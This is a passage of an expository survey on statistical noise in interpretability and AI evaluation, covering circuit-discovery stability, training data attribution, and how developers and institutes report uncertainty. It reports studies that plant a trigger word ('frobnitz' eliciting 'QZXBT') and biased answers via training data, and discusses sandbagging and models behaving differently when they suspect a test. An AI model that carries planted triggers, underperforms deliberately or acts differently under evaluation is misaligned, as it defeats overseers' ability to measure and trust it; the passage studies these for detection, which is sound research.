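*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025; later at ICML 2026) tested how stable EAP-IG's circuits are in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. It used Greater-Than and two other tasks. In the names task, the model reads that Lisa and Sara went to the garden and that Lisa gave a drink to someone, and should answer "Sara". In the verbs task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun.

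They changed the prompts in three ways: drawing bootstrap resamples of the originals, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing. For each pair of resulting circuits, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
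|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

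If two circuits have the same number of edges, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.79 means they share 88%.

The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verbs task. For the five combinations that went through all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2's perfect scores on the verbs task are less impressive than they look, because the circuit has only one edge.

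### Why the bootstrap figure is so low

As with the resampled probe seeds, each bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, and duplicates fill the remaining places. Someone repeating the study would normally use a full set of different prompts, so the result for new datasets is a more direct estimate of what they would find.

But duplicated prompts probably don't explain most of the gap. For a plain average, two bootstrap resamples differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, which is why the bootstrap works.

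The new prompts seem to have differed from the original ones by more than chance. On the names task, circuits from bootstrap resamples disagreed with the full Llama models on 66% and 69% of prompts, and circuits from the original dataset, without any resampling, disagreed on 65% and 69%. Resampling therefore didn't cause the errors. Circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15% and 22%. On Greater-Than, the error rates were around 20% in both tests, yet overlap was still much lower in the bootstrap test, and it isn't clear why.

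### Two edges near the cutoff

Méloux and colleagues also looked at how edge scores vary from prompt to prompt. With exact patching, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds relative noise.

Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. An error of 3% can still change the circuit, because the last step applies a cutoff and a small error can move a score near the cutoff to the other side.

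Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the candidates are A and B. Their true mean scores are 0.100 and 0.099, and each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/1000) = 0.0045 if the scores vary independently. That is more than four times the true gap of 0.001, so B scores higher 41% of the time. Two researchers with separate sets of prompts would pick different edges 48% of the time. Reducing the chance of picking B to 5% would take about 54,000 prompts.

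If the other nine edges in the circuit are stable, swapping A for B gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap can be lower still because the usual selection method builds the circuit outwards from the model's output, adding only edges that connect to a node already in the circuit. If A brings in three further edges, B brings in three others, and the remaining six stay the same, the overlap falls to 6/14, or 0.43.

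Edges A and B have nearly the same effect on the output, so a circuit containing either one could be about equally faithful. A low Jaccard index can therefore mean that the model has several parts of similar importance and the method lists only some of them. This omission is a bigger problem if a researcher then explains what edge A does as if B were not involved.

Using more prompts should make the discovered circuit more stable, since this variance is item noise, meaning it comes from which prompts are sampled. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of samples grew. Edges that start from attention heads were the least stable.

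### Changing the settings

Using more prompts doesn't make the circuit less sensitive to how the method is configured. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on the same prompts, changing how it estimates effects, how it combines scores and what it replaces an edge's value with. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven.

For Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, the overlap with the median circuit fell as low as 0.086, in the version that combined the scores with a median instead of a sum. That version's circuit had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so an overlap of 0.086 means they shared three. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so error rate is no reason to prefer either one.

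Some overlaps were even lower, mainly because the Jaccard index is always low for circuits of very different sizes. For Llama on the names task, one version returned 448 edges and the median circuit had seven. The overlap was 0.016, the highest possible value for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one. A researcher who compares circuits of different sizes should also report how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

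In a wider test on GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and settings together and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Only four appeared in more than 80%, according to the paper's list of the most common edges, though its text gives seven. The method is therefore much more consistent in which edges it excludes than in which it includes.

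### One task, several circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, June 2026) argues that some of this instability comes from the tasks. A model may process "The keys on the cabinet" and "The keys that the man" differently, even though people see them as tests of the same skill.

To test this, they took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in many templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on the verbs task, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates on the other two tasks, and in another small model, Pythia 160M.

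Mixing templates can produce the kind of noise described earlier. If an edge scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If it scores 1 on only a fifth of them, the standard deviation is twice the mean. The average score then depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the sample, and the resulting circuit may not describe how the model handles any one kind.

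This can't fully explain the results of Méloux and colleagues. Their verbs task used a single template, a noun after "The", and the Greater-Than prompts all follow one sentence pattern, yet Greater-Than had some of the lowest overlaps. Their circuits also stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the prompts, perhaps because they averaged over many prompts in each dataset, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

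Two other studies also suggest that circuits depend on the template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found distinct families of circuits for the names task, although some attention heads had the same function in more than one family. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another.

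The second study also shows that the Jaccard index is a poor predictor of whether a circuit will transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Hanna and colleagues had already warned that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since the number of templates is unlimited. They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have few non-zero weights, use the same circuit for every template, and found no good evidence that they do. In a test on Python quotation marks, the average circuit overlap between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar performance.

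### Reducing the instability

Wu and colleagues also proposed a more stable way to score edges, called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and computes the gradient at each. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step, then adds up the results:

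EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × average of the gradients g_k

CEAP: sum of g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here a_k is the edge's value at step k. In an example from the paper, an edge's value changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The edge's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge with a true effect of 1 gets a score of 1 from both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order.

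The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG covered four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each template, it used four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn without replacement from a larger pool, which is closer to collecting new datasets than to a bootstrap. The circuits CEAP found on different sets overlapped more than those from EAP-IG, or about as much. They were not consistently more faithful, so the gain is in repeatability. The comparison leaves out variation between templates, and a better score doesn't remove that variation.

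*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that works with any discovery method. It reruns the discovery 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the prompts. An edge stays in the circuit only if nearly all the runs select it. If the runs disagree, the method abstains and leaves the edge out, so A and B in the earlier example would both drop out.

On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, an edge's status stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

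r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree and p is the chance of deleting each prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the settings for the paper's main image tests, r is 1. To cover 59 changed prompts with the same τ, each run would have to delete 99% of the data. The guarantee therefore covers small edits to one dataset, not a new set of prompts or a new template. Anani and colleagues found that their circuits did at least as well as ordinary ones on some shifted data, but they have not tested language models larger than GPT-2 small.

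### A proposed minimum

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability. They suggest rerunning circuit discovery on at least 100 resamples and requiring a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, a threshold they call tentative.

Most of their own circuits would fail the 0.8 threshold. In the bootstrap column of the table, only GPT-2's single-edge circuit is above it. With new datasets, three of the eight combinations are clearly above it and one is right at it.

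A mean overlap above 0.8 can also hide a second, entirely different circuit. If 90% of the resamples give one circuit and 10% give another with no edges in common, two random resamples match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the mean overlap is also 0.82. This is plausible because the overlaps for GPT-2 clustered around several values, which suggests that the method was switching between a few distinct solutions. Reporting how often each edge appears would reveal this.

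Large circuits also meet the threshold more easily, because even two random selections of 90% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.82. A circuit can also be stable but wrong, as with Llama's verb circuits, which had an overlap of 0.80 with new datasets but disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. Any stability threshold therefore needs an accompanying test of faithfulness, preferably on prompts not used to find the circuit.

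A faithfulness score for a single prompt can also mislead when the full model's output barely changes. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as |1 − c/m|, where m is how far the full model's output moves between the corrupted and clean prompts and c is how far the circuit's output moves. If m is 0.50 and c is 0.54, unfaithfulness is 0.08. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.05, unfaithfulness is 4, although the circuit is off by 0.04 in both cases. They recommend summing c and m over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a small m don't dominate the result.

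### What small circuits can say about safety

None of the three main tasks concerns safety. Each has an answer of one word or number, and a small edit turns a clean prompt into a corrupted one. Deception may take place over a whole conversation, and it is much harder to write a second conversation that differs only in whether the model has a reason to deceive.

The models are also small. In the tests by Méloux and colleagues, GPT-2 had more stable circuits than the larger Llama models. Stability might get worse with size, but the Llama circuits also often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour at all, and many had fewer than 30 edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of a model's edges, which is 300 to 650 edges even in GPT-2 small. Larger, more faithful circuits might be more stable.

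*CircuitSteer* (2026) has more direct evidence. It finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and combines the features' directions into vectors that steer the model away from sycophancy or toxic text. Repeating the search with a second random draw of examples gave circuits whose edges overlapped by 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxicity. The steering vectors hardly changed, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, and their effect on behaviour was nearly the same. Averaging over many features makes the vectors less sensitive to which edges are in the circuit. However, two draws give only a very rough estimate of the spread.

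A claim that steering reduces sycophancy can therefore be repeatable even if a claim about which edges produce sycophancy is not. The first kind of claim still depends on the prompts. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on a sentence about senators, then kept only its edges active for a sentence about teachers and parents. The full model favoured plural verbs by 0.12 in probability, but the circuit alone favoured singular verbs by 0.22. If a developer relies on a circuit to suppress a dangerous behaviour, the most useful repeat is a test on prompts worded differently from those used to find the circuit.

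## Training data attribution: which examples are blamed for a behaviour

Circuit discovery traces a behaviour to components inside a model, while training data attribution traces it to the examples the model learned from. If a model refuses harmless questions, for instance, its developer may want to find the training examples responsible and remove them before training the next version.

Training data attribution estimates how a model would differ if an example had been left out of training. This difference has no single value, because training twice on identical data with different seeds produces two different models. A model retrained without the example and with a different seed will therefore differ from the original even if the example had no effect.

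### Leave-one-out influence and the influence function

The direct method is to train one model on all the data and another without example j, then compare their losses on a test case z:

influence of j on z = L(z; trained without j) − L(z; trained with j).

The loss L is high when the model assigns a low probability to the text of the test case. If the test case is a harmful answer, a positive influence means the training example made this answer more likely.

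Retraining a model for every example costs too much, so researchers usually estimate the result with an influence function:

influence ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j).

N is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(j) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on example j fastest. Training on j pushes the weights the opposite way, so leaving it out moves them along ∇L(j). The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, determines how far the weights move, which is further in directions where the loss curves less. The gradient ∇L(z) then converts this movement into a change in the test loss.

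Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples, and the curvature is 0.5. The gradient is 2 for one of the training examples and 5 for the test case. Removing that example moves the weight by 2/0.5/1,000 = 0.004, which raises the test loss by 5 × 0.004 = 0.02.

The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula under weaker conditions. Training only has to settle in some local minimum. The formula then describes the model at that minimum and leaves out any movement along directions in which the loss is flat. A different seed can lead to a different minimum, with different gradients and a different influence for the same example.

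### An effect of 0.02 in noise of 0.10

Suppose removing an example raises a test loss by 0.02 on average, and the loss varies between trainings on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.10. If someone trains one model with the example and one without it, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14 and will have the wrong sign 44% of the time.

Averaging 100 independent trainings with the example and 100 without it reduces the standard error of the difference to

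√(0.10²/100 + 0.10²/100) = 0.014.

The effect is still only 1.4 standard errors, so a 95% interval would exclude zero in 29% of such studies. Raising that to 80% would take about 390 trainings on the full data and another 390 without the example. The first set can be reused for every example, but the second has to be repeated for each one.

This noise also makes it hard to check an attribution method against real retraining. Some earlier studies found that influence functions predict leave-one-out results poorly, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If the true influences of different examples had a standard deviation of 0.02, and a researcher measured each one with a single pair of trainings, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.14 with those measurements. Averaging 100 trainings on each side would raise the correlation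 to 0.82. A low correlation therefore doesn't show whether the formula is right or wrong.

### How often noise hides the influence

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) had already proposed treating influence as a random variable. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 colour photographs and measured the influence of every training image on every test image by retraining the models. For each comparison they used ten sets of initial weights and the last five saved versions of each model.

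They then computed a p-value for each pair of images, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the true influence were zero. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so for many pairs the noise hid any influence. When every training run started from the same weights and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. The initial weights were therefore the larger source of noise. Model size also mattered, since with a larger vision model the average for the digits was 0.79 even with fixed initial weights.

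These p-values are probably too low. The test treats the 2,500 pairwise differences between 50 models trained with an image and 50 trained without it as independent, although the models come from only ten training runs on each side.

A few pairs showed an influence well above the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these. A stable estimate is not enough to identify them. On the digits, one method, which compares the directions of two gradients, gave consistent estimates of influences that were themselves inconsistent, with an average p-value of 0.003, far below the 0.33 for actual retraining.

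### This model, or any model trained this way

A claim about influence can mean that an example affected one particular model, or that it tends to affect models trained in the same way. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two by splitting the error of a prediction:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between trainings.

No attribution method can reduce the second term. In the earlier example, even a perfect prediction of the average loss would typically differ from the loss of a single training run by 0.10. Fixing the initial weights and data order makes this term zero, so a method could then predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

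The attribution method MAGIC predicts how removing training examples would change a model's loss. It computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. When the language model Gemma 2B was fine-tuned with random 1% portions of its data removed, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed.

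Attribution scores that are accurate for one training run may not carry over to another. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic. Attribution over a full training run failed, but over stretches of 100 steps in their larger model, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of actual retraining. They then scored the same blocks of training text in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

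Attribution scores vary between runs partly because an example's effect depends on when the model sees it. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

Results for whole categories of data were more repeatable. In the arithmetic study, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were over-represented across runs among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues also deleted each category and continued training with three seeds. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of this effect.

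Rankings of single items are sometimes more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared attributions across seeds and saved versions of models for tabular data. Three common methods had stability scores of 0.78–0.85 for single training tasks, and grouping the tasks by origin raised the scores only to 0.84–0.91. Saved versions of the same run may resemble each other more than separate runs do, which would raise these scores.

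An investigator explaining why a deployed model gave a dangerous answer needs to know which training examples influenced that particular model. A developer cleaning a dataset before training a new model needs to know which examples tend to have that influence across training runs, and a ranking from one run may not show this. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would show it, but MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each test case and each seed. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, also used a single seed because of the compute required, and lists this as a limitation.

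### Examples that change the spread

An average over seeds can also hide how much the trained models differ from each other. Suppose that with one example in the training data, every model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests. With a different example instead, nine models in ten never do and the tenth always does. The average is 10% in both cases, but a developer who trains only one model faces very different risks.

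Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models. They train several models on the full data, estimate how each would shift without the example, and compare the original and shifted results. The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. For two bell curves, this distance is

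√((change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)²).

If removing example A moves the mean loss by 0.01 but raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.30, the distance is 0.20. If removing example B moves only the mean, by 0.05, the distance is 0.05. A ranking by distance would put A well ahead of B, even though B moves the mean more.

In a small test where models fitted a curve to a set of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions at one input vary much more between trainings. On handwritten digits, the method also found training images whose removal reduced the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this. These are small models, and the evidence doesn't yet show how well the method's predictions work for large language models.

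### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues also argue that the average effect of removing an example is not enough to rank examples. In their illustration, removing one example always improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another improves it by 1 point in one training run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who retrains once would do better to remove the first example, but one who trains ten models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gains a full point.

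The f-INE method measures how easily a statistical test could tell whether a model was trained with or without a given example. Its score, μ, is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the example changes the average loss by 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, μ is 0.2. Someone who saw one model's loss could then guess correctly whether it was trained with the example only 54% of the time. With μ = 2, they would be right 84% of the time.

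Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE takes measurements throughout a single run. Each measurement compares the gradient of the test case with the gradients of two batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. Because all the measurements share the same initial weights, they can't directly show how much a different seed would change the result.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE in two settings. In the first, they mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits and checked how many of the mislabelled digits each method ranked near the top. f-INE ranked about as many there as TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities during training, and more than influence functions did.

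The second test is closer to a safety investigation. It added 50 biased answers about Joe Biden to a set of instruction examples, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the result, and did the same for abortion. The fine-tuned models chose negative statements more often. For Biden, f-INE ranked over 60% of the planted answers in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. A random ranking would place 20% there.

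Across three training seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than LESS's, relative to their averages. This comparison may favour f-INE, because dividing by the average makes scores near zero look unstable. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the μ furthest from zero, while LESS's scores can be very small. One subtly biased answer scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS.

### A planted behaviour and three seeds

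In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generates itself, so a new seed also changes the training data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". The experiment tested whether gradients could identify the kind of answer that taught the behaviour.

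Nautiyal ran the training three times with identical settings. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each method separates answers with the planted word from those without it, after correcting for the answers' fluency.

| Seed | Trigger prompts that produced the word | AUROC, gradient direction (95% interval) | AUROC, gradient size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 |
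| 1 | 40% | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that the direction of the gradient carries no information about the behaviour, while one who ran only seed 1 would conclude that the direction does and the size doesn't. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the same trained seed 1 model, the AUROC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and the new interval included 0.5. The first interval left out this variation because it was based on a single set of answers.

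The causal effect of the rewarded answers was much more consistent across seeds than the attribution. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing these answers and retraining weakened the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points with all three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. A gradient signal computed only at the planted word also had the correct direction with every seed.

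### Which features shape a model's refusals

Some instability in attribution comes from the test prompts rather than from training. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusals in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They fitted a linear regression that uses the activity of 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict how likely the model is to refuse a prompt. They then estimated how a single training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the regression's weights. One example might strengthen the link between a feature for violent requests and refusal.

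The regression was fitted to three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts to check its stability. The weight vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.8, and 77% to 80% of the weights had the same sign. But the Jaccard index for the five largest weights ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, which means that any two samples shared between two and four of their top five features. Which five features appear to matter most for refusal therefore depends heavily on the sample.

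The attribution scores were unstable too. Half of the fine-tuning examples trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and half trained it to answer harmless ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample.

The model stayed the same throughout, so this variation is item noise and doesn't measure how much the results would change after retraining. The three samples came from the same pool of 5,500 harmful prompts, and any two of them shared about a third of their prompts on average, so completely separate samples would probably agree less.

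Habibi and colleagues also tested whether the attributions help to clean training data. With the help of the scores, they removed 34 refusal examples that seemed to affect the wrong features, then fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 examples. The gain is nine prompts, from one training seed. All 34 removed examples taught refusal, so removing them may simply have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds, and also with 34 random refusal examples removed instead, would show whether the choice of examples mattered.

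## What developers, institutes and standards bodies report about tool noise

A researcher can repeat an attribution experiment after publishing it, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model based on the results available at the time. Developers usually publish many of these results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks.

### Small differences in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Its executive summary condenses dozens of tests into a few pages, so many results get only a short phrase.

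The table compares five such results from autumn 2026. The first two come from this summary and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The fourth comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The last comes from a safety overview by OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Compared with | Result |
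|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Automated audit, overall misaligned behaviour | Opus 5 | "a slight regression" |
| Mythos 5.1 | Factual questions without reference material | Mythos 5 | Slightly lower, "within error bars" |
| Opus 5.5 | Election integrity | Opus 5 | Slightly lower, "within the margin of error" |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of being tested, in audit transcripts | Opus 5.5 | 43% against 36% |
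| GPT-6 Astra | Challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | "significantly safer" |

In the summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares the small difference on factual questions with its error bars, but gives the audit result without a number or an interval.

Whether chance could produce a slight regression depends on the size of the audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier version, describes 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If the newer audit is as large, its scores on a 1-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2, and all sessions are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two models extends 0.12 points either way. When Chen and colleagues allowed for similarities between related scenarios, their intervals became about three times as wide. The same widening here would extend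 the interval to 0.3 or 0.4 points either way. Chance could then easily produce a regression of 0.1 points but would be unlikely to produce one of 0.5 points.

Anthropic's overall judgment doesn't depend on this difference. The company says it raised its assessment of the model's alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of the audit.

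The audit also scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. If two models were equally safe in every respect and the 30 comparisons were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one comparison showed a significant difference at the usual 95% level. Small improvements and regressions on single behaviours are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if Anthropic had predicted them in advance.

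When developers discuss reliability, they often mean something other than repeatability. The Mythos 5.1 card's chapter "Reliability of this alignment assessment" covers the model's internal workings and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Both topics concern systematic error. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This warning is about untested situations, which rerunning the same test would not address.

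Anthropic mentions repetition in its summary of a different kind of test, in which it interviewed Mythos 5.1 about the model's circumstances. It says the model's ratings of its own sentiment were "highly consistent across repeated interviews". Developers' research papers can be more informative than their summaries. In one, for example, Google reports testing 100 seeds for each Gemini probe.

### What a rise from 36% to 43% can show

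Anthropic reports how often models show awareness of being tested in its audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and the model's internal activity. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect its choices. The share of transcripts with a score of 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

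Suppose each percentage again comes from 2,300 independent transcripts. The standard error of the difference between the two newest models is

√((0.43 × 0.57 + 0.36 × 0.64)/2300) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the seven-point rise is about 4 to 10 points, so the finite number of transcripts can't explain it. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is smaller than its own standard error.

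This interval includes the judge's call noise, because the judge scores each transcript separately. It leaves out anything that shifts all of one model's scores together. Interpretability tools could cause such a shift, because tools that read activations usually have to be fitted to each model. If refitting them with a new seed moved each model's percentage by a standard deviation of 2.3 points or more, the 95% interval for the rise would include zero.

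The judge's error rates could also differ between models. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the transcripts in which awareness affects a choice. If it wrongly flags 10% of Opus 5.5's other transcripts, a measured 36% corresponds to a true rate of 32.5%. If it wrongly flags 20% of Mythos 5.2's, perhaps because that model discusses tests more often, a measured 43% corresponds to a true rate of 32.9%. Nearly all of the measured difference would then come from the judge's errors, and repeating the audit would reproduce it. Researchers could check for this by having people label a sample of transcripts from each model.

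cheema raises a more basic problem, which is that the percentage doesn't show how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that acts more safely because it suspects a test could get a reassuring audit score that is both repeatable and wrong.

### What NIST and the UK institute have published

The most detailed American guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is still in development. NIST published an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guidelines cover automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that software can score.

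The draft describes two sources of random variation, the sampling of a model's answers (the target's call noise) and the sampling of test items (item noise). Neither covers the variation in a judge's scores when it grades the same answer twice. The draft also warns that factors outside the statistical analysis, such as prompt format, may add random or systematic variation. It treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

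NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, warns that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on similar questions in general. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions five times. For each model, the variance between questions is 0.16 and the variance between answers to the same question is 0.05. If the claim concerns only these 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(2 × 0.05/1000) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If the claim concerns similar questions in general, and the two models' accuracy is uncorrelated across questions, the standard error is 4.1 points. A 4-point lead would then be convincing evidence of a difference on the benchmark, but not on similar questions in general.

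NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models as one way to analyse such data. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty,

where the difficulties come from a common distribution. NIST applied the approach to 22 models on three benchmarks. On two sets of reasoning questions, the models averaged about 83%, but they answered individual questions about simple tables more consistently than individual logic questions. An average of 83% would hide this difference.

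The questions in all three benchmarks have set answers, so the variation comes from the tested models and not from a judge. The same kind of equation can include a term for the judge, as in a framework UK AISI described in July 2025. One coefficient in that framework could represent the effect of using a language model instead of a human as the grader. If human graders fail 10% of answers and the coefficient is 0.5, the language model would fail 15.5%. The method gives a range of plausible values for the coefficient, which is useful when there are few human grades.

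### Advice from the network of institutes

UK AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside organisations that run existing automated tests. The guide builds on NIST's guidelines and still links to their initial public draft.

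The network advises evaluators to run several trials per item, check judges against human ratings on a representative sample, and consider using several judges or scoring guides. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature 0, for example because of batching. It recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the target's, which would let someone later trace why a verdict changed.

The guide requires results to include a standard error or an interval, but doesn't specify which sources of variation these should account for. An evaluator could run each item five times, score each answer once and report an interval without measuring how often the judge's verdict changes on the same answer.

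The network also suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result. This prevents the selection bias that comes from tuning on the test itself, but it makes the reported result noisier. If an evaluator has 500 items and keeps 125 for the final test, the standard error of a 50% score rises from 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more.

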